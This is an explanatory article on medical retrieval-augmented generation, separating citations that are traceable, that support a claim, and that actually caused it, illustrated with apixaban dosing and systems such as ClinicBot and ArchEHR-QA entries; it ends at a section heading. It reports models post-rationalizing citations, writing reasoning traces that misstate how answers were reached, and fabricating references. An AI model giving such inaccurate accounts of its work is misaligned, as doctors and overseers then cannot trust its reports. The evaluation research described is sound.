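# Evidence-grounded medical reasoning with retrieval-augmented generation: how far source traceability guarantees faithful reasoning

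## What do traceable, supported and faithful mean?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents, places the passages it finds in a language model's input, and asks the model to answer a question from them. Developers of medical systems fill the collection with clinical guidelines, research papers, drug labels and patient records. They usually ask for citations too, so that a doctor can read the source behind a statement. What the doctor learns from reading it depends on three things that people often merge: whether a reader can trace the claim to a particular passage, whether the passage supports the claim, and whether the passage influenced what the model wrote.

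A language model is a program that continues text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts well which word or word fragment comes next in an enormous body of writing. Much of what that writing contains ends up stored in the weights, and this store is called the model's parametric memory. It lets a model answer many medical questions without any documents, but *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) notes that it contains nothing about events after training, and that even the largest models are poor at memorising facts that the training text rarely mentions. A model may therefore lack a newly revised dosing rule or an obscure drug interaction.

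RAG fills both gaps by supplying text when a user asks a question. The system searches for passages, which are pieces of guidelines, papers or records that it retrieves and cites as units, and pastes them, numbered, into the model's input. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a typical instruction, which told the model to answer only from the numbered excerpts, cite each claim by number, and reply that the evidence was insufficient where the excerpts fell short. In this common design, a citation is a bracketed number that the model predicts like any other word. The model can still draw on its parametric memory despite the instruction, and no separate log records which passage a sentence came from.

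Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before or alongside the answer. For a dosing question, the trace might list the patient's age and weight, compare them with the thresholds in a guideline and end with a dose. The trace is generated text, like the answer, so it may not accurately record how the model reached that answer, even though it reads as if it does.

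### One patient, one dose

Suppose an 82-year-old patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, and needs a dose of the anticoagulant apixaban (Eliquis). The atrial fibrillation is nonvalvular, meaning the patient has no mechanical heart valve and no serious narrowing of the mitral valve. The patient weighs 58 kg, has a serum creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) of 1.1 mg/dL, and takes no interacting drugs.

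The dosing rule stands in the drug's official US label, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Eliquis, revised in April 2025, gives 5 mg twice daily as the usual dose in nonvalvular atrial fibrillation. The dose falls to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients with at least two of these characteristics:

- age of 80 years or more
- body weight of 60 kg or less
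- serum creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more

The patient meets the age and weight criteria. The creatinine is below its threshold, but two criteria are enough, so the right dose is 2.5 mg twice daily.

That same dose appears in two other places in section 2.1 of the label. Patients take 2.5 mg twice daily to prevent clots after hip or knee replacement, and to prevent recurrence after at least six months of treatment for deep vein thrombosis or pulmonary embolism (clots in the deep veins or the lungs). A search for apixaban doses could easily return all three passages.

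### A working link and a supporting passage

A claim, meaning a single checkable statement in an answer, is traceable if a reader can get from it to an identified passage in an identified version of a source. The version matters because passages can move. In FDA's 2012 label for Eliquis, the rule on reducing the dose was in section 2.2. In the 2025 label, that rule is in section 2.1, and section 2.2 covers children. A citation to "Eliquis label, section 2.2" that didn't specify the version would therefore lead the doctor of an 82-year-old using the 2025 label to a table of paediatric doses.

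In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) use "source traceability" more broadly, to cover an answer's origin, the procedure that produced it, the limits of its evidence and its later corrections. The narrower sense used here is close to what they call claim traceability. They argue that a bare list of sources does not meet even that standard, because readers must guess which source goes with which claim.

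A cited passage supports a claim if the passage, read on its own, justifies the claim. Many papers call this citation correctness. Suppose a system answers that the patient should take 2.5 mg twice daily and cites the passage on preventing recurrent clots. The dose is right, the link opens at a real paragraph of the current label, and a hurried doctor will find "2.5 mg" and "twice daily" in it. But the paragraph is about people who have already had months of treatment for a clot, and nothing in it applies to atrial fibrillation, so the answer is traceable but the citation does not support it.

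Whether a passage supports a claim also depends on how fully the claim is stated. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, note that models often attach a citation to a fragment such as "tallest", when the full claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. Similarly, all three passages in section 2.1 match the fragment "2.5 mg twice daily", but only one supports the full claim that an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has nonvalvular atrial fibrillation should take that dose.

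A supported claim can still be false, since an outdated passage can fully support an outdated claim. Peng and Feng also ask whether the source is adequate, meaning that it suits the user's situation and intended action. If the patient also had triple-positive antiphospholipid syndrome, a clotting disorder, the dosing passage would still support a dose of 2.5 mg, but another part of the same label recommends against using apixaban for such patients.

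### When the passage supports the claim but did not produce it

If the system gives the same answer but cites the right passage, the one with the three criteria, the citation supports the claim. The model may still not have needed the passage, because the rule has been in the label since 2012 and the model could well have learned it in training. It may have produced the dose from parametric memory and then attached a passage that fitted, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

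In that case, causal use is missing. A model uses a passage causally if the passage influences what it writes, so that a relevant change to the passage would change the output or the way the model reached it. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) distinguish the questions "Could this source support the claim?" and "Did this source cause the claim?" A checker who has only the answer and the source can settle the first question but not the second.

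Wallat and colleagues build both into their definition of citation faithfulness. A citation that links a statement to a document is faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. the document is among those the system retrieved for the model
2. the document supports the statement
3. the document causally affected the statement

In their example, a model is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and answers Berlin. Document 1 gives Berlin as the capital, and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. Citing document 1 is faithful if the model took the answer from it. If the model answered from its training and then looked for a document containing that answer, the citation is post-rationalized, even though the output is identical. A reader can detect the problem from the output only if the post-rationalizing model picks document 2 merely because it contains the word "Berlin".

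In the faithful version of the apixaban answer, the model reads the three criteria, finds that the patient meets two of them, writes 2.5 mg twice daily and cites the passage. A doctor could not tell this answer from the post-rationalized one by reading it. Changing the weight criterion in the passage to 50 kg or less would reveal the difference. The patient, who weighs 58 kg, would then meet only the age criterion, so a model working from the passage should write 5 mg. A model answering from memory would still write 2.5 mg and cite the passage, which now contradicts it.

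An unchanged answer would not quite prove, however, that the model had not relied on the original passage. A model that had relied on it might detect that the edited one is odd and answer from memory instead. Wallat and colleagues require only that altering the relevant information should change either the statement or the process behind it, so they want evidence about the process as well as the output. Van Dort and Heuss go further and hold that nobody can assess faithfulness without looking inside the model.

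A passage can also influence an answer without supporting it. If the model in the earlier example really did take its 2.5 mg dose from the cited passage on recurrent clots, removing that passage might have changed the dose. The citation then correctly identifies where the number came from, but it still fails the second condition because the passage gives no reason to prescribe that dose to this patient.

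Causal use matters little for a single claim if a doctor has read the right passage and seen that it justifies the dose. It matters more when nobody checks a claim or when the sources change. If the FDA lowered the weight threshold next year, a system that works from its sources would follow the new label, while one that answers from memory could keep recommending the old dose and cite the new label for it. Wallat and colleagues also observe that medical documents are often so complex that checking support is difficult, which leaves readers relying on the mere presence of a citation.

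Wallat and colleagues list faithfulness as one of four qualities of a good citation. Another is correctness, which means the same as support. The other two are appropriateness, which means that the citation is relevant and meaningful, and comprehensiveness, which means that the citations cover all the key points of the answer. They illustrate failures of the last two with a question about how long a character called Gabby spends in a coma in the novel *The Choice*. The model attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", which only restate the question, and none to "three months", the fact the user wanted. A medical answer that cites three sources for apixaban being an anticoagulant and none for the dose has the same defect, and its useless citations would raise its average correctness score.

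### A metric called faithfulness

Readers of the RAG literature will meet "faithfulness" in a weaker sense. The evaluation framework Ragas, which Es and colleagues introduced, calls an answer faithful if its claims can be inferred from the retrieved text. One language model splits the answer into short statements and then judges, statement by statement, whether the retrieved text supports it. The score is

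F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| the number that pass. An answer with four statements, three of which pass, scores 0.75. This is a measure of support, and a fairly loose one, because it compares each statement with all the retrieved text together. The answer that cited the recurrent-clot passage could get full marks, provided that the atrial fibrillation passage sat somewhere in the input.

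Bal and Puhan unintentionally showed that such a score is a poor measure of whether a model used the retrieved text. They compared five search methods on 250 biomedical questions and scored the answers with DeepEval, a toolkit whose faithfulness metric also measures agreement with the retrieved text. Mean faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieval, and rose to 0.978 when they gave the model no documents. Bal and Puhan explain that without retrieved text, an answer has nothing to contradict. The answers that no document could have influenced therefore scored as the most faithful, although they scored far lower on relevance to the question (0.287, against 0.658 to 0.701 with retrieval).

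From here on, "support" means what these metrics are meant to measure, whatever a given paper calls it, and "citation faithfulness" always includes causal use.

### Plausible reasoning and faithful reasoning

The stricter sense of "faithful" comes from research on explaining the decisions of language-processing systems. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

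Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. If a panel of cardiologists approves a reasoning trace, they have established that the trace is good cardiology, but the model may have reached its dose another way. Better user performance doesn't prove that explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system, even though every highlight would misreport the model's reasons.

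Reasoning is faithful when the written steps reflect what determined the model's answer. Han, Lee and Do (2026) test this in *RFEval* with two conditions. Stance consistency requires that the trace, any explanation and the final answer take the same position, or that the output openly justifies a change. Causal influence requires that the stated reasoning affect what the model writes next. To test for it, they insert flawed reasoning that argues for a different answer and check whether the later reasoning or the final answer changes position. The model counts as faithful on a question only if the original output and the one produced after the insertion are both consistent and the insertion caused such a change.

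For the apixaban patient, the inserted text might omit the weight criterion and give reasons for 5 mg. A model that then answered 5 mg would pass despite the wrong dose, because the definition deliberately excludes accuracy. A model that reasoned towards 5 mg in its trace but answered 2.5 mg without explaining the change would fail, even though 2.5 mg is the correct dose.

Reasoning can also be faithful when the citation is not, and vice versa, as Khan and Bhuyan (2026) point out in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. A trace may faithfully report the comparison of age and weight with the thresholds while the citation points to the wrong passage. Or the citation may name the passage that produced the dose while the trace attributes the dose to the patient's kidney function, which at 1.1 mg/dL played no part in the rule.

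Both notions refer to a process that nobody observes directly, so every test of them is a proxy. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation would be strictly faithful and proposed grading faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Testing remains difficult because, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), different proxies may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and their results can vary between tasks and models.

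## How does a retrieval system connect an answer to guidelines and patient records?

A RAG system can show a doctor where a claim comes from only if it keeps track of each passage from the original document to the finished answer. Developers first choose the documents, split them into passages and label each passage. When a question arrives, software searches for passages, ranks them and places the highest-ranked ones in the prompt, the text the model receives as input. The model then writes its answer, and either the model or a separate program attaches the citations. The system can lose information about the source at any of these steps.

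### Choosing sources and splitting them

The simplest source to retrieve from is a single document. *ClinicBot* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) describes a diabetes chatbot that draws only on the American Diabetes Association's (ADA's) Standards of Care for 2025, so every citation refers to the same edition. The ADA reissues the standards each year, so someone has to rebuild the collection each time. *MED-COPILOT* (Chen, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinical assistant built on 118 guidelines from the World Health Organization and 525 from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance for England. Each passage in such a collection needs a date, because the guidelines change at different times.

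Renumbering sentences can break a citation. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026) published *ArchEHR-QA*, a set of hospital notes with numbered sentences. In version 1.2, they renumbered the sentences in the development cases to start from 1 instead of 0. A citation to sentence 5 made under version 1.1 now opens the sentence before the intended one, but the link still appears to work.

Documents have to be split into passages that make sense on their own. Many systems cut a document every few hundred words, regardless of content. In the apixaban label, such a cut could separate the three criteria for a lower dose from the words "nonvalvular atrial fibrillation", so the passage would no longer specify which patients it covers. Chen and colleagues avoid this by following the guideline's headings, so that each passage holds one recommendation, decision step or clinical scenario. They store each passage's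 source, section title and position in the text. Nananukul and Kejriwal sort the ADA guideline into recommendations, tables and explanatory text, label each unit with its section, identifier and page number, and check the results by hand against the original PDF. They also keep each recommendation's evidence grade, a letter that shows how strong the supporting evidence is.

Rewriting a text loses more of its content than splitting it does. MED-COPILOT also turns its guidelines into a graph that links diseases, drugs and procedures by relations such as "contraindication". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the graph may omit nuances in the full text. A reader can recover them because the graph's elements link back to the guideline sections, but a model that receives only a summary of the graph can't.

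### Searching and ranking

Keyword search looks for passages that share words with the question. A common method, BM25, gives more weight to rare words and corrects for passage length. It works well for drug names but badly for synonyms. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) had this problem in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* when they matched questions from an online health forum to hospital notes. A patient might write "pelvic" where the note had "inferior perineal". They added standard descriptions of diagnoses to both texts before running BM25.

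Vector search handles synonyms better. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software then compares the question's vector *q* with each passage's vector *p*, often by cosine similarity:

sim(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A high score means that the texts are about similar things, but one may still not support the other. All three apixaban passages could therefore score well. Some systems combine the two methods. MED-COPILOT, for example, finds similar patients by adding a keyword score to an embedding score, using a weight that Chen and colleagues tuned on 100 cases.

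A reranker can then read the question together with each of the top passages and put them in a better order. Hosen, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, similarly used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model to score each sentence of a patient's note from 1 to 5 for relevance. The software kept sentences that scored 4 or 5, and accepted those that scored 3 only if there were none. If the call to the model failed, the software took the first three sentences of the note. These would have valid sentence numbers like any others, even though the model had not checked their relevance.

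Passages usually keep their identifiers through searching and ranking. But systems rarely show the doctor the scores or the rejected passages, so the doctor can't tell whether a passage with an important exception ranked just below the cutoff.

### What the model receives

Passages typically enter the prompt as numbered text, so the model receives the page, edition and evidence grade only if developers include them. Software can add these details back later by looking up the passage number.

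The prompt may also contain more than the listed evidence. Hosen and colleagues gave the model both the selected sentences and the complete note, with an instruction to prioritise the selected sentences. The complete note helps the model interpret phrases such as "the procedure", which may refer to something several paragraphs earlier, but it also means that a fact in the answer could have come from an unlisted sentence. Their score for medical concepts measures the overlap in concepts between the answer and a reference answer, so it can't show whether the model used the selected sentences, the rest of the note or its parametric memory. The score therefore can't prove that the system kept to the evidence provided, as Hosen and colleagues argue it does.

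### ClinicBot: following the structure of a guideline

ClinicBot uses the guideline's structure to select and order text, whereas other systems rank text by its similarity to the question. A language model first assigns the question to one section, such as "Diagnosis & Screening" or "Management of Diabetes in Pregnancy". The software then always takes that section's recommendations first, followed by its tables of diagnostic criteria and then its explanatory text. Nananukul and Kejriwal use this order because they think clinical authority should decide what comes first. Ranking by similarity can put background text ahead of the recommendation it explains, because the background may resemble the question more closely.

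The drawback is that the model receives recommendations only from the section chosen first. A question about a pregnant woman's blood glucose could plausibly go to either of those two sections, so the model could miss a relevant recommendation in the other.

OpenAI's GPT-4o writes an answer of two or three sentences from the selected material. A separate section of citations links claims to numbered recommendations and table rows. Before the user sees anything, a language model checks the answer again. It rejects claims that lack a citation, requires any numerical threshold to match the retrieved text exactly, and returns a refusal if the section doesn't contain enough evidence.

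Nananukul and Kejriwal's demonstration contains an error that these checks would miss. For a 45-year-old man with a fasting glucose of 130 mg/dL, ClinicBot retrieves a recommendation under which 100 to 125 mg/dL indicates prediabetes, then answers that 130 mg/dL indicates prediabetes. Under the ADA's criteria, 126 mg/dL or more points to diabetes, which a second test would normally have to confirm. The claim is traceable and the range is copied correctly, but the cited passage contradicts the answer. Exact matching misses this because it compares the answer's threshold with the guideline's, and compares neither with the patient's result.

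Nananukul and Kejriwal tested ClinicBot on 30 diabetes questions and report 96% accuracy. That figure counts 19 fully correct answers and 10 that were correct but incomplete. The remaining answer was wrong. They compared the answers with experts' answers but did not score the citations.

### MED-COPILOT: adding similar patients

Doctors also reason from patients they have seen before, so MED-COPILOT searches 36,000 patient cases alongside its guidelines. Half come from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, and Chen and colleagues converted these to a standard format of symptoms, findings, assessment and plan. The other half come from Synthea, a program that simulates patients. A doctor who follows a link to a "similar patient" may therefore reach a rewritten note or a simulated patient's history.

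The retrieved material affects the answers overall. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored 84.6% without retrieval, 85.1% with similar patients, 87.0% with the guideline graph and 91.2% with both. These are averages over many questions, so we can't tell from them which passage, if any, changed a particular answer.

Users can switch either source off and ask again to check roughly whether it matters in a given case. The program also highlights parts of a similar patient's record in yellow or red to mark them as important. Users can misread these highlights because the program calculates importance from similarity to the user's question, so a red phrase may have had no effect on the answer.

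### ArchEHR-QA: linking answers to a patient's notes

ArchEHR-QA tests the same kind of linking on patient records. Soni and Demner-Fushman, of the US National Library of Medicine, paired questions from a public health forum with real discharge summaries from the MIMIC databases. Because the questions and notes come from different people, the researchers edited details of the questions to match the notes, such as changing "mother" to "father". Each sentence in a note excerpt is numbered and labelled essential, supplementary or not relevant. In the first 134 cases, an excerpt has on average about 26 sentences, of which fewer than seven are essential.

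Even a good answer can contain claims that the patient's record doesn't support. In one case, a relative asks why a 59-year-old man needed emergency surgery on his aorta. Sentence 1 of the note records that he arrived for repair of a ruptured aneurysm, a burst bulge in the artery, and sentence 2 describes the operation. The clinician cites sentence 1 for the rupture and sentence 2 for the graft. The clinician also warns that a patient with such a rupture will die without immediate repair, but cites nothing for this because it comes from medical knowledge, not the note.

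A sample answer from a language model has a different problem. It cites sentence 3 for the claim that surgeons operated to save the man's life after his heart had stopped twice during the operation. Sentence 3 does mention the two cardiac arrests, but they can't be the reason for starting the operation because they happened during it. The clinician makes a similar leap but words it more cautiously.

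The 2026 shared task, a contest in which teams run their systems on the same data, divided the work into four parts:

1. rewrite the patient's question as a clinician would put it, in at most 15 words
2. select the minimal set of note sentences needed to answer it
3. write an answer of at most 75 words, using only information from the note
4. link each sentence of an answer written by a clinician to the note sentences that support it

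In *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2026 Shared Task* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026), the organisers count 198 submitted runs from 43 teams. Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues (2026), in *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, give the leading results:

| Task | Test cases | Measure | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question interpretation | 47 | average of four text-comparison scores | 31.2 |
| Evidence identification | 47 | F1 | 63.7 |
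| Answer generation | 47 | average of six text-comparison scores | 36.3 |
| Evidence alignment | 147 | F1 | 81.5 |

The scores for the two writing tasks mostly reflect how closely a text resembles a clinician's version. A good answer in different words loses points, so a score of 36.3 does not mean that 36% of the answers were right.

F1 combines precision (P), the share of selected items that are correct, with recall (R), the share of correct items that the system found:

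F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best system for identifying evidence, from Majeedi and colleagues, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to classify the sentences five times and kept those chosen at least three times. Its precision was 60.2% and its recall 67.6%, so it missed about a third of the essential sentences. Precision rose to 77.8% when supplementary sentences also counted as correct, so many of its extra choices were reasonable. The labels are also open to dispute. In the first 134 cases, reviewing clinicians agreed with 77.1% of the original labels, and a second reviewer agreed with 84.7% of the revised ones.

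Alignment scores were much higher, and the best system reached a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 75.9%. But these systems linked sources to sentences a clinician had written, so they had no part in producing the answer. Their success shows that software can find good sources for a text without information about how it was produced, an ability that a system needs in order to post-rationalize.

### Three ways to attach a citation

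A retrieval system can attach citations while the model writes, search for them afterwards, or build the answer from sentences copied from the sources. Each method can provide some guarantee that the software enforces however the model behaves.

| Method | How the citation arises | What the software can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Citing while writing | The model writes a passage number as part of its answer | The passage exists and was in the prompt, if the software rejects invalid numbers |
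| Searching afterwards | A later step looks for a passage that fits the finished sentence | The passage exists at the stated location |
| Copying verbatim extracts | Software inserts stored sentences into the answer | The passage exists at the stated location, and the quoted words match it |

None of these methods guarantees that the passage supports the claim, or that the model used it to reach its conclusion.

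A model that cites passages by number as it writes can produce a number that matches no passage, so software has to check the numbers to guarantee that each cited passage exists. Irankhah and Fodeh (2026) used such a check when selecting evidence in *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, discarding any sentence number that did not occur in the case.

A system can also remove links after the model has written them. In one version of Irankhah and Fodeh's system, a model drafts an answer with citations. A second step rewrites it using only the cited sentences, removes the citation numbers and cuts the text to 75 words. The final answer therefore no longer shows which sentence the model attached to each fact. A later program could add citations again, but only by matching the answer to source texts, without using the draft.

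Searching afterwards works by matching texts in this way. For the alignment task, Irankhah and Fodeh added links between answer and note sentences whose embeddings were sufficiently similar. This added links that their models had missed, and a version that included them achieved their best F1 on the development cases, 88.8. The added links agree better with clinicians' judgements, but they were added only because the sentences had similar wording.

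Some of these systems have a model judge whether an answer depends on a particular note sentence. In *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026) had a model write several candidate answers with citations, then classify a note sentence as essential only if removing it would leave those answers unsupported. They argue that it is easier to judge which sentences a model relied on after it has answered than to judge relevance in the abstract. The approach came third in identifying evidence, with an F1 of 62.9. Majeedi and colleagues' alignment system similarly has a model judge whether an answer would lose specific evidence if a note sentence were removed. In both systems the model judges this by reading, without deleting the sentence and generating the answer again, so the result is a judgement about support rather than a test of causal use.

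In 2025, Soni and Demner-Fushman compared three ways of producing cited answers, using three openly available models and 100 test cases. The models cited while answering, answered first and added citations in a second step, or answered from sentences that software had already selected. For all three models, answering first generally gave the best results, and using preselected sentences gave the worst. The highest F1 for matching the essential sentences was 51.8%, from Meta's Llama 4 with citations added afterwards.

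The poor result for preselected evidence may be due more to how the sentences were selected than to selecting them before writing the answer. The software chose sentences by cosine similarity, and the model could not use any that it missed. Majeedi and colleagues also wrote their answers from preselected sentences, but selected them much more carefully. They came fourth in answer generation, though with a different model and different test cases.

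The advantage of citing afterwards is weak evidence about whether the cited text influenced the answer. In Soni and Demner-Fushman's experiment, the note was in the prompt while the model answered, so a sentence cited later could well have influenced the answer. If a model answers without any documents and software then searches for a source, the passage it finds can have influenced the answer only if the model was trained on the same text.

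### Copying the source word for word

The verbatim method gives the strongest guarantee. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes such a system, built for the previous year's contest. A model or a smaller classifier first selects relevant sentences from the note. A language model then drafts a template suited to the question, and the software inserts the selected sentences unchanged, with their numbers. The quotation takes its wording directly from the note, so editing a selected sentence there would change the quotation too.

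A model still chooses the sentences and writes the text around them. For the man with the ruptured aneurysm, the template opens with a line introducing the reasons for the emergency repair. Two sentences about the rupture and the operation follow, then a third about his wound healing well. The three sentences match the note except for small differences in how a date and some measurements are written, but the template presents the state of the wound after surgery as a reason for the surgery.

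Exact wording is also hard to keep when answers must be short. Kovács and colleagues often had to have a model summarise the filled template to meet the task's 75-word limit. The short version of this answer paraphrases the second sentence and reduces the third to "See also" and its number. The number still leads to a real sentence, but the answer no longer makes a claim for that sentence to support. The researchers acknowledge the loss of exact wording and the risk that the template itself contains errors.

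### Alternating search and reasoning

A difficult case may need several searches, because what to look up next depends on what the first search found. Hosen and colleagues cite i-MedRAG, which refines its queries over several rounds of retrieval. In such systems, the model writes a query, and software runs it and adds the results to the prompt. The model then continues its reasoning and writes either another query or the answer. Developers can also train a model to search this way, as they did for the diagnostic system Deep-DxSearch.

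For the 82-year-old patient who needs apixaban, the first query might retrieve the three criteria for a lower dose. The model could then search the patient's record for age, weight and creatinine, and the label for interactions with the patient's other drugs. Each query appears in the reasoning trace, so a doctor can follow the search and notice if, for example, the model never looked up the creatinine.

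The software that runs the searches can also log every query, the passages it returned and their versions. This log is more reliable than the model's own account of its searches, because a separate program records each search as it happens. If the log covers everything that entered the prompt, a passage missing from the log can't have influenced the answer, except through what the model learned from that passage in training.

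The log can't show whether a passage in the prompt affected the answer. Even if it records that the dosing criteria and the patient's weight both arrived before the model wrote 2.5 mg, the dose may have come from parametric memory. The wording of the queries sometimes hints at the dose's source. If the first query was "apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily elderly", the model had produced the dose before it retrieved any evidence. A neutral query such as "apixaban dose atrial fibrillation" doesn't indicate where the dose came from.

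## Do the cited sources support what the answer says?

Checking whether the cited sources support an answer requires only the answer and the cited passages. Researchers have checked thousands of medical answers this way, sometimes by hand but more often with a second language model. The share of claims they found supported ranges from about a third to nearly all, because both the systems and the researchers' standards for support differ.

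Most studies of medical RAG still don't check whether the retrieved text supports the answer. Of the 157 such studies reviewed in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026), only 41 tested whether answers were grounded in the retrieved text, and 22 verified the evidence in fine detail.

### Splitting, judging and counting

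A support check first splits the answer into claims, as Ragas does. The sentence "The patient is 82 and weighs 58 kg, so the right dose is 2.5 mg twice daily" contains three, and a passage may support only one of them. The checker then compares each claim with its cited passages to determine whether they entail it, meaning that a reader who accepted the passages would have to accept the claim. The usual verdicts are full support, partial support, no support and contradiction. The checker can be a person, a language model or a smaller classifier trained for the task.

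Two ratios summarise the verdicts:

citation recall = claims that their cited passages fully support / all claims

citation precision = citations whose passage supports the claim / all citations

Suppose a system answers the apixaban question with five claims and four citations.

| Claim | Cited source | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The usual dose in nonvalvular atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice daily | Label, atrial fibrillation passage | Yes |
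| Patients who meet two of three criteria take 2.5 mg | Label, atrial fibrillation passage | Yes |
| This patient weighs 58 kg | Patient's record | Yes |
| This patient should take 2.5 mg twice daily | Label, recurrent-clot passage | No |
| Apixaban causes less major bleeding than warfarin | None | No |

Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 3/4, or 75%. If the system deleted the bad citation, precision would rise to 100% but recall would stay at 60%, and the doctor would know no more about the dose. A high precision score is therefore of little use without the recall score.

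Citations to patient records need a stricter test than citations to guidelines. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that investigate health records, counts a claim as supported only if the evidence comes from the right patient and hospital encounter and matches the time the claim refers to. If the weight of 58 kg came from an admission two years ago, the third claim would fail, and recall would drop to 40%.

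### Real references that don't support the claim

Many audits check only whether a reference exists. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026), two reviewers looked up every reference that five systems gave in answers about a birth defect of the urethra. All 47 references from OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, were real. The reviewers classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 references as fabricated, and 34 of the 40 from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned guidelines only in general terms.

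*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026), a similar check using orthopaedic guidelines, found that 49.34% of ChatGPT-5's citations had fully correct bibliographic details. It calls that figure an upper bound on reliability, because a citation with correct details can still be to an irrelevant paper.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) examines citations in models' answers to open questions in biomedical research. A model judge compared 4,649 citations that led to real papers or trials with the claims beside them. The cited work supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong source in 15.9%. A second judge put the share of wrong sources at 10.6%, so the exact rate depends on the judge, but both found hundreds of them.

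### Searching a large medical library

A RAG system can cite good evidence only if its search finds some. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) followed the evidence from the search to the finished answer, using 80,502 judgements by 18 medical experts. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B each answered 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half the questions came from patients on an online consultation platform, and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the search returned 16 passages from a combined collection of PubMed, clinical guidelines, textbooks, a medical education site and Wikipedia.

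Each question came with an expert's answer and a list of "must-have" statements drawn from it, 1,925 in all. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one of these statements, even partly. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the passages covered 33% of the must-have statements.

Kim and colleagues then examined which passages the models cited. They defined precision as the share of cited passages that were relevant, and recall as the share of relevant retrieved passages that the model cited. Precision was 41.2% for GPT-4o and 43.0% for Llama, and recall was 48.6% and 27.5%. These measures differ from the citation precision and recall defined above, because a passage can fully support the sentence beside it and still count as irrelevant if that sentence was not on the must-have list.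 The figures are therefore stronger evidence that the models choose poorly among passages than that 59% of GPT-4o's citations failed to support their sentences.

Both models also cited works that the search had not returned, which made up 10.2% of GPT-4o's references and 37.8% of Llama's. When the researchers looked for these works online, they could not confirm 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's.

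Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers without a single factual error fell by 6 percentage points, from 68%, and Llama's fell by 1 point, from 39.5%. The accuracy of individual statements fell by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama, and coverage of the must-have statements fell by 0.4 and 5.4 points, respectively. The smallest of these differences are uncertain because the experts agreed only moderately on which statements were factual (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement).

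Some of the errors began with the search. GPT-4o judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal without retrieval but abnormal with it, apparently because a retrieved passage gave an upper limit of 25 ng/mL that did not fit the patient. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character.

But GPT-4o's statements were almost as accurate when they cited an irrelevant passage (95.2% correct) as when they cited a relevant one (97.1%). Llama's accuracy fell more, from 93.8% with relevant passages to 85.5% with irrelevant ones. With a strong model, a reader can therefore infer very little about the quality of a citation from the correctness of the statement.

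Kim and colleagues improved the results by adding a filter and query rewriting. The filter, trained on the experts' labels, discards irrelevant passages. In query rewriting, the model first answers the question, and the software uses that answer as the search query. Compared with no retrieval, the two together raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12.0 points on MedMCQA and 8.2 points on MedXpertQA, both sets of multiple-choice medical questions. GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same sets, but nothing on three others where it already scored well.

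These are gains in correct answers, and Kim and colleagues did not report whether citations improved too. Query rewriting could well raise support scores simply because a search that starts from the model's own answer is more likely to return passages that agree with it.

### Searching a single guideline

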